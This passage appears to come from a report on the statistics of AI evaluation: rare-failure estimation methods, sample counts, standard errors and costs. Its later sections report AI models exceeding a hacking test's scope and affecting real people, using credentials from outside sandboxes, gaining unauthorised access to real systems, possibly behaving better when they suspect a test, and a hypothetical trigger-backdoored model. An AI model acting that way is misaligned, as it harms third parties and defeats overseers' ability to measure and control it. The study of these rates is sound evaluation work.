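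Some estimates are far smaller. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. One rewording of the question raised it to 0.15%. Direct sampling can confirm the second estimate but not the first, which might be tiny only because the proposal neglected the main route to a harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single requests to models that don't reason before answering.

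The method in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates a model's failure rate without reweighting. The evaluator measures the failure rate on interpolated versions of the model that fail often, then extrapolates to the original model along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The method works with any pass-or-fail check, including one on a long conversation, but the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

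### Tilting towards a score

A single proposal may not reach the rarest outputs, so Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a series of proposals in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, produced 100-token continuations that were very hard to read. The prompt was fixed, so the randomness was again in the output. They measured reading difficulty with the automated readability index, which estimates a reading age from the lengths of words and sentences.

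Each proposal distribution multiplied a continuation's probability by e^(−λφ), where φ is its readability score and λ sets the strength of the *tilt*. At λ = −1, a continuation that scores 14 becomes e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely relative to one that scores 4. To sample from a tilted distribution, the software cut the current text at a random point and had the model rewrite the rest. It accepted the new version if the score moved in the desired direction, and sometimes even if it didn't. The researchers used ten strengths of tilt in each direction, then combined all the samples with weights to recover the original distribution.

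Dorman and colleagues gave tilting and direct sampling about 400 million tokens each. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million continuations, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an outcome with a probability of 7 in 10 million. Tilting produced samples at readability scores whose estimated densities were orders of magnitude too low for direct sampling to measure. The researchers don't give a single figure for how much more efficient tilting is. When they doubled the number of rewriting steps, some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they consider those estimates correct only to an order of magnitude.

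Tilting suits readability because every text has a readability score, so the software can check whether a rewrite is closer to the target. A pass/fail grader doesn't show which failures came close, so Dorman and colleagues recommend substituting a score that varies smoothly and correlates with the event. The basic method needs no token probabilities, so outsiders could use it on a closed model if the model's interface lets them continue a partial answer.

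### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and directs more of the sampling to promising partial outputs. Suppose an output must clear three stages to pass, and 1% of the outputs that reach each stage clear it. The pass rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

The evaluator runs 10,000 outputs to the end of the first stage, where about 100 survive, then makes 100 copies of each survivor and has the model continue every copy independently. About 100 of these 10,000 copies survive the second stage, and the evaluator repeats the process for the third. The estimate is the product of the three observed survival rates. Each rate has a relative error of about 10%, so the product has a relative error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 34 million complete outputs for the same precision, while splitting generates as much text as 10,000 complete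 outputs if the stages are equally long.

That calculation assumes all survivors have the same chance of clearing the next stage. Suppose instead that one survivor in 100 always clears the second stage and the others never do. The pass rate is still one in a million, but 37% of the time a group of 100 survivors contains none that can clear the second stage. The estimate is then zero, however many copies the evaluator makes.

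When an event has no natural stages, the evaluator can score every output and raise a threshold step by step. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this, setting the thresholds during sampling. If half the outputs exceed each new threshold, 30 rounds are enough to estimate a probability of about one in a billion.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used this form of splitting on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where the randomness is in the input. Text is difficult to improve in small steps, so they worked with activations from just before the model's output layer. They scored each activation by how far the target token was ahead of or behind the highest-scoring other token. After each round, they moved the surviving copies at random, keeping them above the threshold and close to typical activations.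 The result is a probability under a distribution fitted to real activations, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that worked and returned zero, while QLD's estimates were too high. The splitting estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more. Splitting matched or beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD did better under measures that heavily penalise underestimates, because it tends to overestimate.

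Wu and Hilton had ranked importance sampling first after adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. This adjustment turns an estimate of zero into a usable number, which may explain the difference. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probability can't make this adjustment.

Even the values used as ground truth are noisy at this scale, because a probability of one in a billion produces only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs, for a standard error of 48%. The estimators' errors were much larger, with a spread from token to token of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. Parulekar and Liu don't report any saving over direct sampling.

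### Weighted Ensemble sampling

In basic splitting, the evaluator discards every output that misses a threshold. Weighted Ensemble sampling, which comes from protein simulations, keeps some outputs from every group and adjusts their weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to text, with a fixed prompt and random outputs.

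Suppose 100 partial outputs each have a weight of 0.01, and at a checkpoint two of them look promising. Those two have a total weight of 0.02, and the other 98 have a total weight of 0.98. The software copies the promising outputs until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the others to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. The model then continues all 100. If five of the promising copies end in the rare event and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

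Because each group keeps its total weight, a bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of grouping on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples. The direct-sampling row and the saving for Angell and colleagues' method are calculated from the published figures.

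| Method | Standard deviation of one estimate | Runs that returned zero | Saving in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2.9 in 100,000 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 7.0 in 100,000 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, groups by toxicity so far | 4.8 in 100,000 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, groups by activations, then by toxicity | 2.0 in 100,000 | 3% | 2.16 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 in 100,000 | 11% | 0.6 |

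A saving below 1 means direct sampling would have been more precise with the same number of samples. The toxicity of the text so far is a poor guide because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. The model's activations contain earlier signs. But 2.16 is the best result among several choices of layer, and another choice saved only 1%. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of one estimate is larger than the rate, and reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million samples.

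Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to the direct count, with errors from 1% to 73%. But the direct count found only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, which is consistent with any rate from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, so it can't show whether a method is accurate to within a few percent.

The tests on Llama-3.1-8B used harmful requests with compliance rates of 0.25% to 3.8%, which are high enough to measure by direct sampling. At a rate of 2.6%, the estimates from 1,024 samples had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, about the same as direct sampling would give. At 0.25%, the standard deviation was 0.07 points, less than half that of direct sampling, but this figure is based on only five runs.

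Weighted Ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. In another toxic-story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the existing samples, the best Weighted Ensemble estimate was 28.5. Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1, because its proposal favoured stories that met the original definition and undersampled many that met only the new one.

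### The probability of a known solution

An evaluator who has a correct solution and access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance that the model would write exactly that solution. The evaluator runs the model once over the text, looks up the probability of each token given those before it, and multiplies these probabilities. The result is a lower bound on the pass rate, because the model could also pass with other solutions. The calculation has no resolution limit and can return 10⁻²⁰ as easily as 10%.

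The bound is usually far too low to be useful on its own. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, the product is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even if the model solves the problem half the time with different wording. For a model that reasons before it answers, the text has to include the reasoning, which makes the product even smaller. The evaluator must also use the probabilities under the test's sampling settings. If top-p sampling excludes any token in the solution, the whole solution has a probability of zero.

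The same quantity can still help predict pass rates. In their study of Pythia models, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

−ln(pass@k) = ξ + K · (−ln G)^κ,

where G is the average probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's reference solutions, and ξ, K and κ are constants for each k. Since G averages probabilities and not their logarithms, the few solutions that the model finds most likely largely determine its value.

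Because the fitted constants stay stable over about five orders of magnitude of training compute, an evaluator could fit the curve to very small models. But the formula requires G for the target model, so a forecaster must either wait until that model is trained or forecast G too. At large k, forecasts based on G were also slightly less accurate than those based on training compute.

### Milestones and expert help for agents

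An agent run can take hours, so even a few hundred samples are expensive. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a series of fallbacks for tasks that an agent never completes in ordinary runs.

The first fallback is to divide the task into *milestones*, such as downloading software, creating a Bitcoin wallet and generating an address. The evaluator starts the agent from each milestone, measures how often it reaches the next one, and multiplies the rates. This is splitting with stages chosen by a person. If a task has two milestones, each with a pass rate of 1 in 20, the overall rate is 1 in 400. Testing each milestone 100 times gives an estimate with about a tenth of the variance of 100 complete runs, for roughly the same compute.

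If the agent never gets past a milestone, an expert helps it. In the *expert best-of-N* method, the agent produces N possible next actions, the software sorts them by probability, and the expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action on the list, the evaluator multiplies the estimated pass rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). If expert help fails too, the evaluator's last fallback is to use the probability that the model assigns to a human-written solution.

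Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone and expert methods, mostly with GPT-4o, on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times to measure the true rate. When they required the agent to complete every milestone in order, the milestone estimates matched the true rates on nine tasks. On the tenth, the estimate was 0.1% and the true rate was 1%. Only seven of 100 attempts had reached the first milestone, all with poor work that made the next step harder. Starting the second stage from a human-written solution instead gave an estimate of 4.3%, which was too high.

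A real evaluation would usually count any run that ends in the right result. Under that rule, the true rate was above the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks, though only narrowly on two. On one task, the milestone estimate was 56%, but the agent succeeded 91% of the time. Agents skipped milestones, completed them in a different order or found other routes, and the milestone method counts none of these as progress. This bias is dangerous in a safety evaluation because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

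The expert method's estimates were too low on all ten tasks, often by a wide margin. In the easiest task, the agent only had to submit a number, then repeatedly double it and submit the result. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. Even when the expert always picks the first action on the list, the formula halves the estimate at every step, so ten trivial steps reduce it to 0.1%. Adding easy steps to an easy task can therefore give it the same estimate as a hard one, so no formula can convert these estimates into actual pass rates.

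Højmark and colleagues suggested multiplying the share of the N actions that make progress at each step. This gave 98% for the doubling task and followed the true rates more closely overall, but it assumes that an agent never recovers from a bad action. None of the ten tasks had a true rate below 1%, so the test doesn't show how any of these methods perform on the much smaller rates they are meant for.

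### Checking estimates that direct sampling cannot reach

The most common way to check a method is to compare its estimates with direct counts, using events frequent enough to sample directly. The check is only as accurate as the direct count, which needs about 100 passes for a 10% relative error, and most published comparisons at the lowest rates have only a few passes. A method that works for events with a rate of 1 in 1,000 may also fail at 1 in a billion, where the event may happen in a different way.

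Evaluators can check estimates of somewhat lower rates by pooling problems. Suppose a method estimates a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 on each of 100 problems. Drawing 10,000 direct samples from each problem should produce about ten passes in total. If it produces none, the estimates are almost certainly too high, since correct estimates would lead to that result only about once in 20,000 times. If it produces 30, the estimates are too low on average, though the total doesn't show which problems are responsible.

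An evaluator can also test whether the method recovers a known probability, such as that of a specific short output, which can be calculated exactly from the model's token probabilities. For the event of interest, the estimate should be at least the probability of any known solution, and normally below the rule-of-three bound from direct samples that all failed.

Running the method again with a different proposal can reveal an error, but two proposals can also agree on a wrong estimate. In the example with two openings, one proposal might favour "Sure" and the other "Step 1". Each would usually give an estimate of 0.0001, although the true rate is 0.0002. The evaluator can fix this by drawing half the samples from each proposal and calculating every weight against the mixture of the two. Both openings are then common, and the estimate rises to 0.0002.

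Comparing samples cannot reveal a failure that none of the samples come close to. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A sampling method would have to find an input that convinces the model that the year is 2032. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases, but the ones that work on Wu and Hilton's benchmark have been tested only on transformers with up to four layers.

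## How many samples evaluators of frontier models report

Evaluators draw far fewer samples from frontier models than researchers draw from small ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, most capability scores are averages over five runs per problem. Anthropic used more runs on some tests, including 10 or 15 for each of the 66 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 16 for each of the 71 physics problems in CritPT-Corrected. It used four for each of the 49 research-level mathematics problems in ArXivMath.

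Outside evaluators' counts vary more. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the same model 43 times on a hacking challenge, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 mathematics problems. It also graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI conducted, and one run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

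The last column of the table gives the exact 95% upper bound on a problem's pass rate if every run fails. The rule of three is too loose for so few runs.

| Evaluator and test | Problems | Runs per problem | Upper bound after no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for capability scores | varies | 5 | 45% |
| Anthropic, ArXivMath | 49 | 4 | 53% |
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10 or 15 | 26% or 18% |
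| Anthropic, CritPT-Corrected | 71 | 16 | 17% |
| METR, hard software tasks | 38 | not given with the result | 95% if one run each |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking challenge | 1 | 43 | 6.7% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 290 | 32 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath | 290 | 16 | 17% |
| Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath | 290 | 1 | 95% |

Counts this small can support some claims. METR, for example, found that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in its earlier tests had solved. Five failures in five runs are also strong evidence that a model is unreliable, because a model with a 90% pass rate would fail every run in only one of 100,000 sets of five runs. But they are weak evidence that the model can't do the task at all, because a model with a 10% pass rate would fail all five runs 59% of the time.

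In the institute's hacking challenge, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 10% to 36%. If the true rate is 21%, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would miss this behaviour 31% of the time.

Some outside assessments also depend on the developer's own runs. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on one task, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. When an outside evaluator relies on a developer's scores, the developer's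 sample counts limit the resolution of both assessments.

### Two standard errors that measure different things

Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks and similar run counts. Anthropic says the second error is larger because a given model solves two-thirds of the science tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

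The smaller figure seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It matches the formula for independent results, √(p(1 − p)/N), with every run counted separately. The formula gives 1.6 points for Fable 5.1, which averaged 55.8% over 990 runs, and 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, which averaged 60.9% over 660 runs. An error that small could include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks only if all 66 tasks had almost the same pass rate.

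If pass rates on Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead follow the distribution that Wang fitted to other benchmarks, Fable 5.1's standard error is about 1.1 points for a repeat on the same tasks and about 4.5 points for a wider population of similar tasks. The published standard error lies between these two values, so it is not accurate for either purpose. On the same assumption, Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 is 2.2 standard errors for a repeat on the same tasks. For the wider population, the lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if the two models' pass rates have a correlation of 0.9.

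### What 32 runs added on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. In October 2025, Epoch AI used 290 private problems from its first three tiers to find out how many the models of the time could solve.

GPT-5 solved about 85 problems in an average run. The number it had solved at least once rose to 101 after two runs, 114 after four, 123 after eight, 130 after 16 and 134 after 32. The 31 extra runs added about 49 problems, but each doubling of the number of runs added fewer than the one before.

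Epoch AI pooled these results with 95 other runs of various models. Together, the models solved 165 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other system solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14. Epoch AI says this is probably because ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search.

The curve also flattens faster than the power law that Brown and colleagues found in many of their experiments. Under a power law, each doubling of k would multiply −ln(pass@k) by the same factor. Here the factor rises from about 0.86 for the first doubling to 0.96 for the last, which suggests that many of the remaining problems have pass rates of zero or well below 1 in 32. Epoch AI extrapolated the shrinking gains and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% and the whole pool below 70%, but acknowledged that a curve rising very slowly without a ceiling would also fit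 GPT-5's results.

As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 100 more times on each. It failed every time. For each problem, 100 failures put the pass rate below 3%. Including the 32 earlier failures would make the bound look tighter than it is, because Epoch AI picked these problems for having no passes.

Ten problems are also a small share of the 125 that remained unsolved. If another 100 runs each would have solved 31 of the 125, a random draw of ten would still have missed all 31 about 5% of the time. Solving those 31 would have raised the share of problems solved from 57% to 68%. The check therefore makes it unlikely that more runs would solve a very large number of the remaining problems, but it doesn't rule out a gain of about ten percentage points.

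Epoch AI gives an example of what these runs could miss. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each one right half the time. The pass rate is then 1 in 1,024, and the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. With 100 attempts, the chance is 9%.

The settings also affected the scores. In an earlier run with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, GPT-5 scored 25% and exceeded the limit on 3% of problems. It scored 29% with a limit of 1 million tokens, which Epoch AI then used for all 32 runs. A software bug also made GPT-5 run at medium reasoning effort instead of high, so its ceiling at high effort could be a few points higher.

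These results describe the models of October 2025, when the best single-run score that Epoch AI had seen was 29%. Epoch projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. On ArXivMath, a different test of research-level mathematics, Anthropic reported 91.3% for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, although some of the source papers may have been in the model's training data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A zero count for GPT-5 on a problem therefore doesn't mean that these newer models can't solve it.

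### How research papers choose their counts

Researchers testing small models can draw more samples per problem. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method on models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. It used 128 samples per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have 100 problems in total, and 16 per problem on MATH and a programming set, which have 500 test problems each. If every sample fails, the upper bound on a problem's pass rate is 2.3% with 128 samples and 17% with 16.

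The total number of samples differs much less, at 12,800 for the three contests together and 8,000 for each of the larger sets. But the contests have so few problems that solving one more AIME problem, even just once in 128 attempts, raises a model's pass@128 by 3.3 points.

Sample counts also limit what a model can learn during training. If a type of solution has probability q, a group of G training samples has at most a Gq chance of containing it. Yang and colleagues used groups of ten, so a solution that appears once in 1,000 samples would appear in at most 1% of ordinary groups. Their method steers the model towards less common lines of reasoning so that training can reward rare solutions more often.

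FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering and research tasks, and the strongest models often work on a single task for close to 20 hours. At 20 hours per run, running every task five times would take 3,400 hours of agent time.

### What a 3.1% misconduct rate can show

Safety tests often cover many scenarios but run each one only a few times. In the automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour, Anthropic ran about 4,150 investigations, two for each starting scenario. If none had found a particular behaviour, and the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its average rate across scenarios would be about 0.07%. For any single scenario, with only two runs, the bound would be 78%.

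In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The rate was 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios.

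That is more than the roughly two dozen independent scenarios per model needed to show that Mythos 5.2 does better than Mythos 5. An evaluator would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. With 1,800 each, the two rates correspond to about 56 and 59 scenarios, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to +1.4 percentage points. A test of this size can reliably detect an increase from 3.1% to about 4.9%, so Sonnet 5.5's rate of 5.1% is significantly higher than Mythos 5.2's if the scenarios are independent.

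A paired comparison, in which both models face the same scenarios, would need fewer of them. If Opus 5.5 also misbehaved in half of the scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 did, the requirement would fall to about 65,000. In the most favourable case, Opus 5.5 would misbehave in every scenario in which Mythos 5.2 did and a few more, and the requirement would be about 4,000, which is still more than twice the number Faisal reports.

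Scenarios that share a setting can also give related results. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic test, in which agents get routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish. According to Faisal, its roughly 1,700 scenarios come from 26 sandboxes, or about 65 per sandbox. If outcomes within a sandbox have a correlation of just 0.05, the 1,700 scenarios give only as much information about sandboxes in general as roughly 400 independent ones would.

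Among the newest models in that test, the share of scenarios with misaligned use of outside material ranged from 0.6% to 1.6%. That gap is statistically significant with 1,700 independent scenarios but not with 400. When Anthropic added three safeguards, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models. If the scenarios are independent, a count of zero puts the average rate below 0.18%. If all scenarios in a sandbox tended to give the same result, the evidence would be closer to 26 tests with no misaligned use, and the rate could be as high as 11%.

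Instructions that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it, a much larger effect than the gap between 3.1% and 3.3%. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so even a precise rate would not show how often models leave their sandboxes in ordinary use.

Trials with human participants are much smaller. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two biology and chemistry exercises with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The 95% interval for 13 out of 16 is 54% to 96%.

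### Suspected tests and uncertain denominators

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and taking more samples doesn't correct that bias. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect such suspicion from models' internal activity. The investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

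This could reverse the order of the two models. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the same shares applied to the sandbox test and that neither model ever misbehaved when it suspected a test. Mythos 5.2's rate in the remaining scenarios would then be 3.1%/0.57, or 5.4%, and Opus 5.5's would be 3.3%/0.64, or 5.2%. Both rates would still be far below Mythos 5's 39%.

Models might also misbehave too rarely for a test to catch. Anthropic lists the ability to intentionally take actions very rarely as one that could help a model evade safeguards. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a harmful action in each scenario would have an 84% chance of completing 1,800 scenarios without taking it.

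Developers can search far more transcripts from past runs than they can generate for one test, but the rate they find then depends on which transcripts they count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a hacking test. The search found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real systems, a rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of runs. That scan found the same four cases and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million.

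The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mostly because the larger collection includes many runs in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, so they are not independent events. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model could have reached an outside system, but neither total measures that directly.

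### What to publish with a score

Evaluators should publish the number of passes and runs for each problem, because readers can't check a standard error or identify problems with zero passes from an average and a run count alone. With these counts, readers could also calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of runs, separate sampling noise from differences between tasks, and make paired comparisons. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they could determine which standard error is right. Safety evaluators should also report which scenarios share a sandbox or a starting prompt.

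On a small benchmark, readers can sometimes work out a missing run count from the score. The ArXivMath leaderboard gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 65.99% on 49 problems. That score matches 97 passes out of 147, which is three runs per problem, and no whole number of passes in four runs per problem would produce it. Mythos 5.1's 91.33% matches 179 passes out of 196, which is four runs per problem, so the published comparison probably uses different numbers of runs for the two models.

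Evaluators should also report the runs they leave out of the headline score, and why. Anthropic does this for ProgramBench, where it excluded 34 of 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. For FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks, it gives Fable 5.1's score at medium reasoning effort, where the score is highest, and also charts the other four levels. Anthropic attributes the decline at higher effort to unrequested edits. But if five settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best score would be too high by about 1.2 standard errors on average, and a reader who saw only that score would not know to allow for this.

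## What samples cost and how cost limits precision

Detecting a pass rate p on one problem with 95% probability takes about 3/p samples, which cost about 3c/p dollars at c dollars per sample. An evaluator with B dollars to spend on the problem can therefore reliably detect pass rates down to about 3c/B, and halving the price of a sample halves that limit.

### The price of a smaller pass rate

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the largest published cost records for agents. It covers nine models tested on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. At that average, one run costs as much as nearly 50,000 of the samples Schaeffer and colleagues drew from Pythia models.

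At $1.84 a run, showing that the pass rate on one task is below 1% takes 300 failed runs and costs about $550. Lowering the bound to 0.1% raises the cost to about $5,500, or about $550,000 for 100 tasks tested separately. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs, or $184,000 for a single task.

Bounding only the average pass rate across those 100 tasks below 0.1% takes 3,000 failed runs in total, or $5,500.

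The price of a run also varies greatly between models and benchmarks. The table shows the cost per task for some of the leaderboard's runs, calculated by dividing each run's published total by the number of tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Cost per run | Bounding one task below 1% | Bounding one task below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SciCode (scientific programming), no tools | $0.002 | $0.55 | $5.50 |
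| o3, ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | $0.11 | $34 | $340 |
| Average of all runs | $1.84 | $550 | $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4, GAIA (questions that need web research) | $10 | $3,100 | $31,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning, AssistantBench (web errands) | $24 | $7,100 | $71,000 |

Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because repeats cost too much. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, because they expected one pass to cost about $20,000.

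### What the published bills contain

The EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies how researchers test AI, collected bills like these in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, April 2026). The article reports that "a single GAIA run on a frontier model", meaning one pass through the whole benchmark, cost $2,829. If that pass covered the 165 questions that Kapoor and colleagues used, each question cost about $17.

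The model was o3, released in April 2025, and it scored 28.5%. The cost figure comes from the live leaderboard, and the original paper's GAIA table lists no cost above $1,686. In that table, o3 scored 32.7% for $136. The leaderboard run cost 21 times as much because it used a different *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent.

The Hugging Face article also cites a $22,000 test by the Exgentic project, which found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. The article attributes the spread to the choice of scaffold, although a comparison of whole agent configurations can also reflect differences between models. Kapoor and colleagues' SciCode results show that scaffolds alone can have an effect that large. They ran nine combinations of model and reasoning setting with and without tools. Adding tools multiplied the cost by 12 to 66 (median 27) and raised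 accuracy in only three of the nine.

An evaluator who chose the cheaper scaffold could detect pass rates about 27 times smaller for the same money, but they would be the pass rates of a different agent. A model that needs a tool to solve a problem may never solve it without one, however many samples the evaluator draws.

By the article's estimate, repeating every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The averages would be more reliable, but a model that failed a task all eight times could still have a true pass rate of 31% on that task. Running every test 3,000 times would cost $120 million.

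Grading adds to the cost of some samples. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at a cost of about $9,500 per evaluation, or $475 per paper. About $66 of the cost per paper is for grading by a model. Using OpenAI's o1 as the grader would raise that to about $830, more than the attempt itself costs. Bounding the pass rate on one paper below 0.1% would cost about $1.4 million with the cheaper grader.

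The total of $46,000 for 242 benchmark runs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) doesn't independently confirm the leaderboard's $40,000, although the article describes it as a reproduction. The paper took its costs from the leaderboard itself, and attributes the difference to runs that the leaderboard added later. It puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the benchmarks at about $800.

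### Prices for the models of 2026

The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold, provides more recent prices. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what one pass through each of the index's five benchmarks cost in June 2026. Dividing that cost by the number of tasks in the benchmark gives the price per run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
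|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $1.43 | $1.52 | $1.87 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $1.47 | $0.92 | $1.62 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $4.39 | $2.81 | $1.24 |
| GAIA | 165 | $7.91 | $0.74 | $1.80 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $12.48 | $5.56 | $1.19 |

No model is the cheapest on every benchmark, so the same budget can give one model the finest resolution on one benchmark and the coarsest on another. Bounding Claude 5's pass rate below 0.1% on every task in SWE-bench Verified would take 3,000 runs of the benchmark at $715 each, or about $2.1 million.

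Open-weight models can be far cheaper to evaluate. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance agents, has 40 tasks that each agent attempts five times. These 200 runs cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models, while the same number of tokens would cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's list price. With $1,000, an evaluator could run Opus 4.8 about 88 times per task and detect pass rates as low as about 3.4%. With the cheapest open-weight model, the evaluator could run each task about 6,400 times and detect rates as low as about 0.05%.

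Benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 still use very few runs. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tested 12 agents once on each of 48 computer-science research tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 58%. All 12 agents failed on 16 of the tasks, but those tasks may still be within reach, because 12 failures on a task only put the agents' average pass rate on it below 22%. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and other models three times in each of 47 simulated worlds. A model that fails all three runs in a world could still have a pass rate as high as 63% there.

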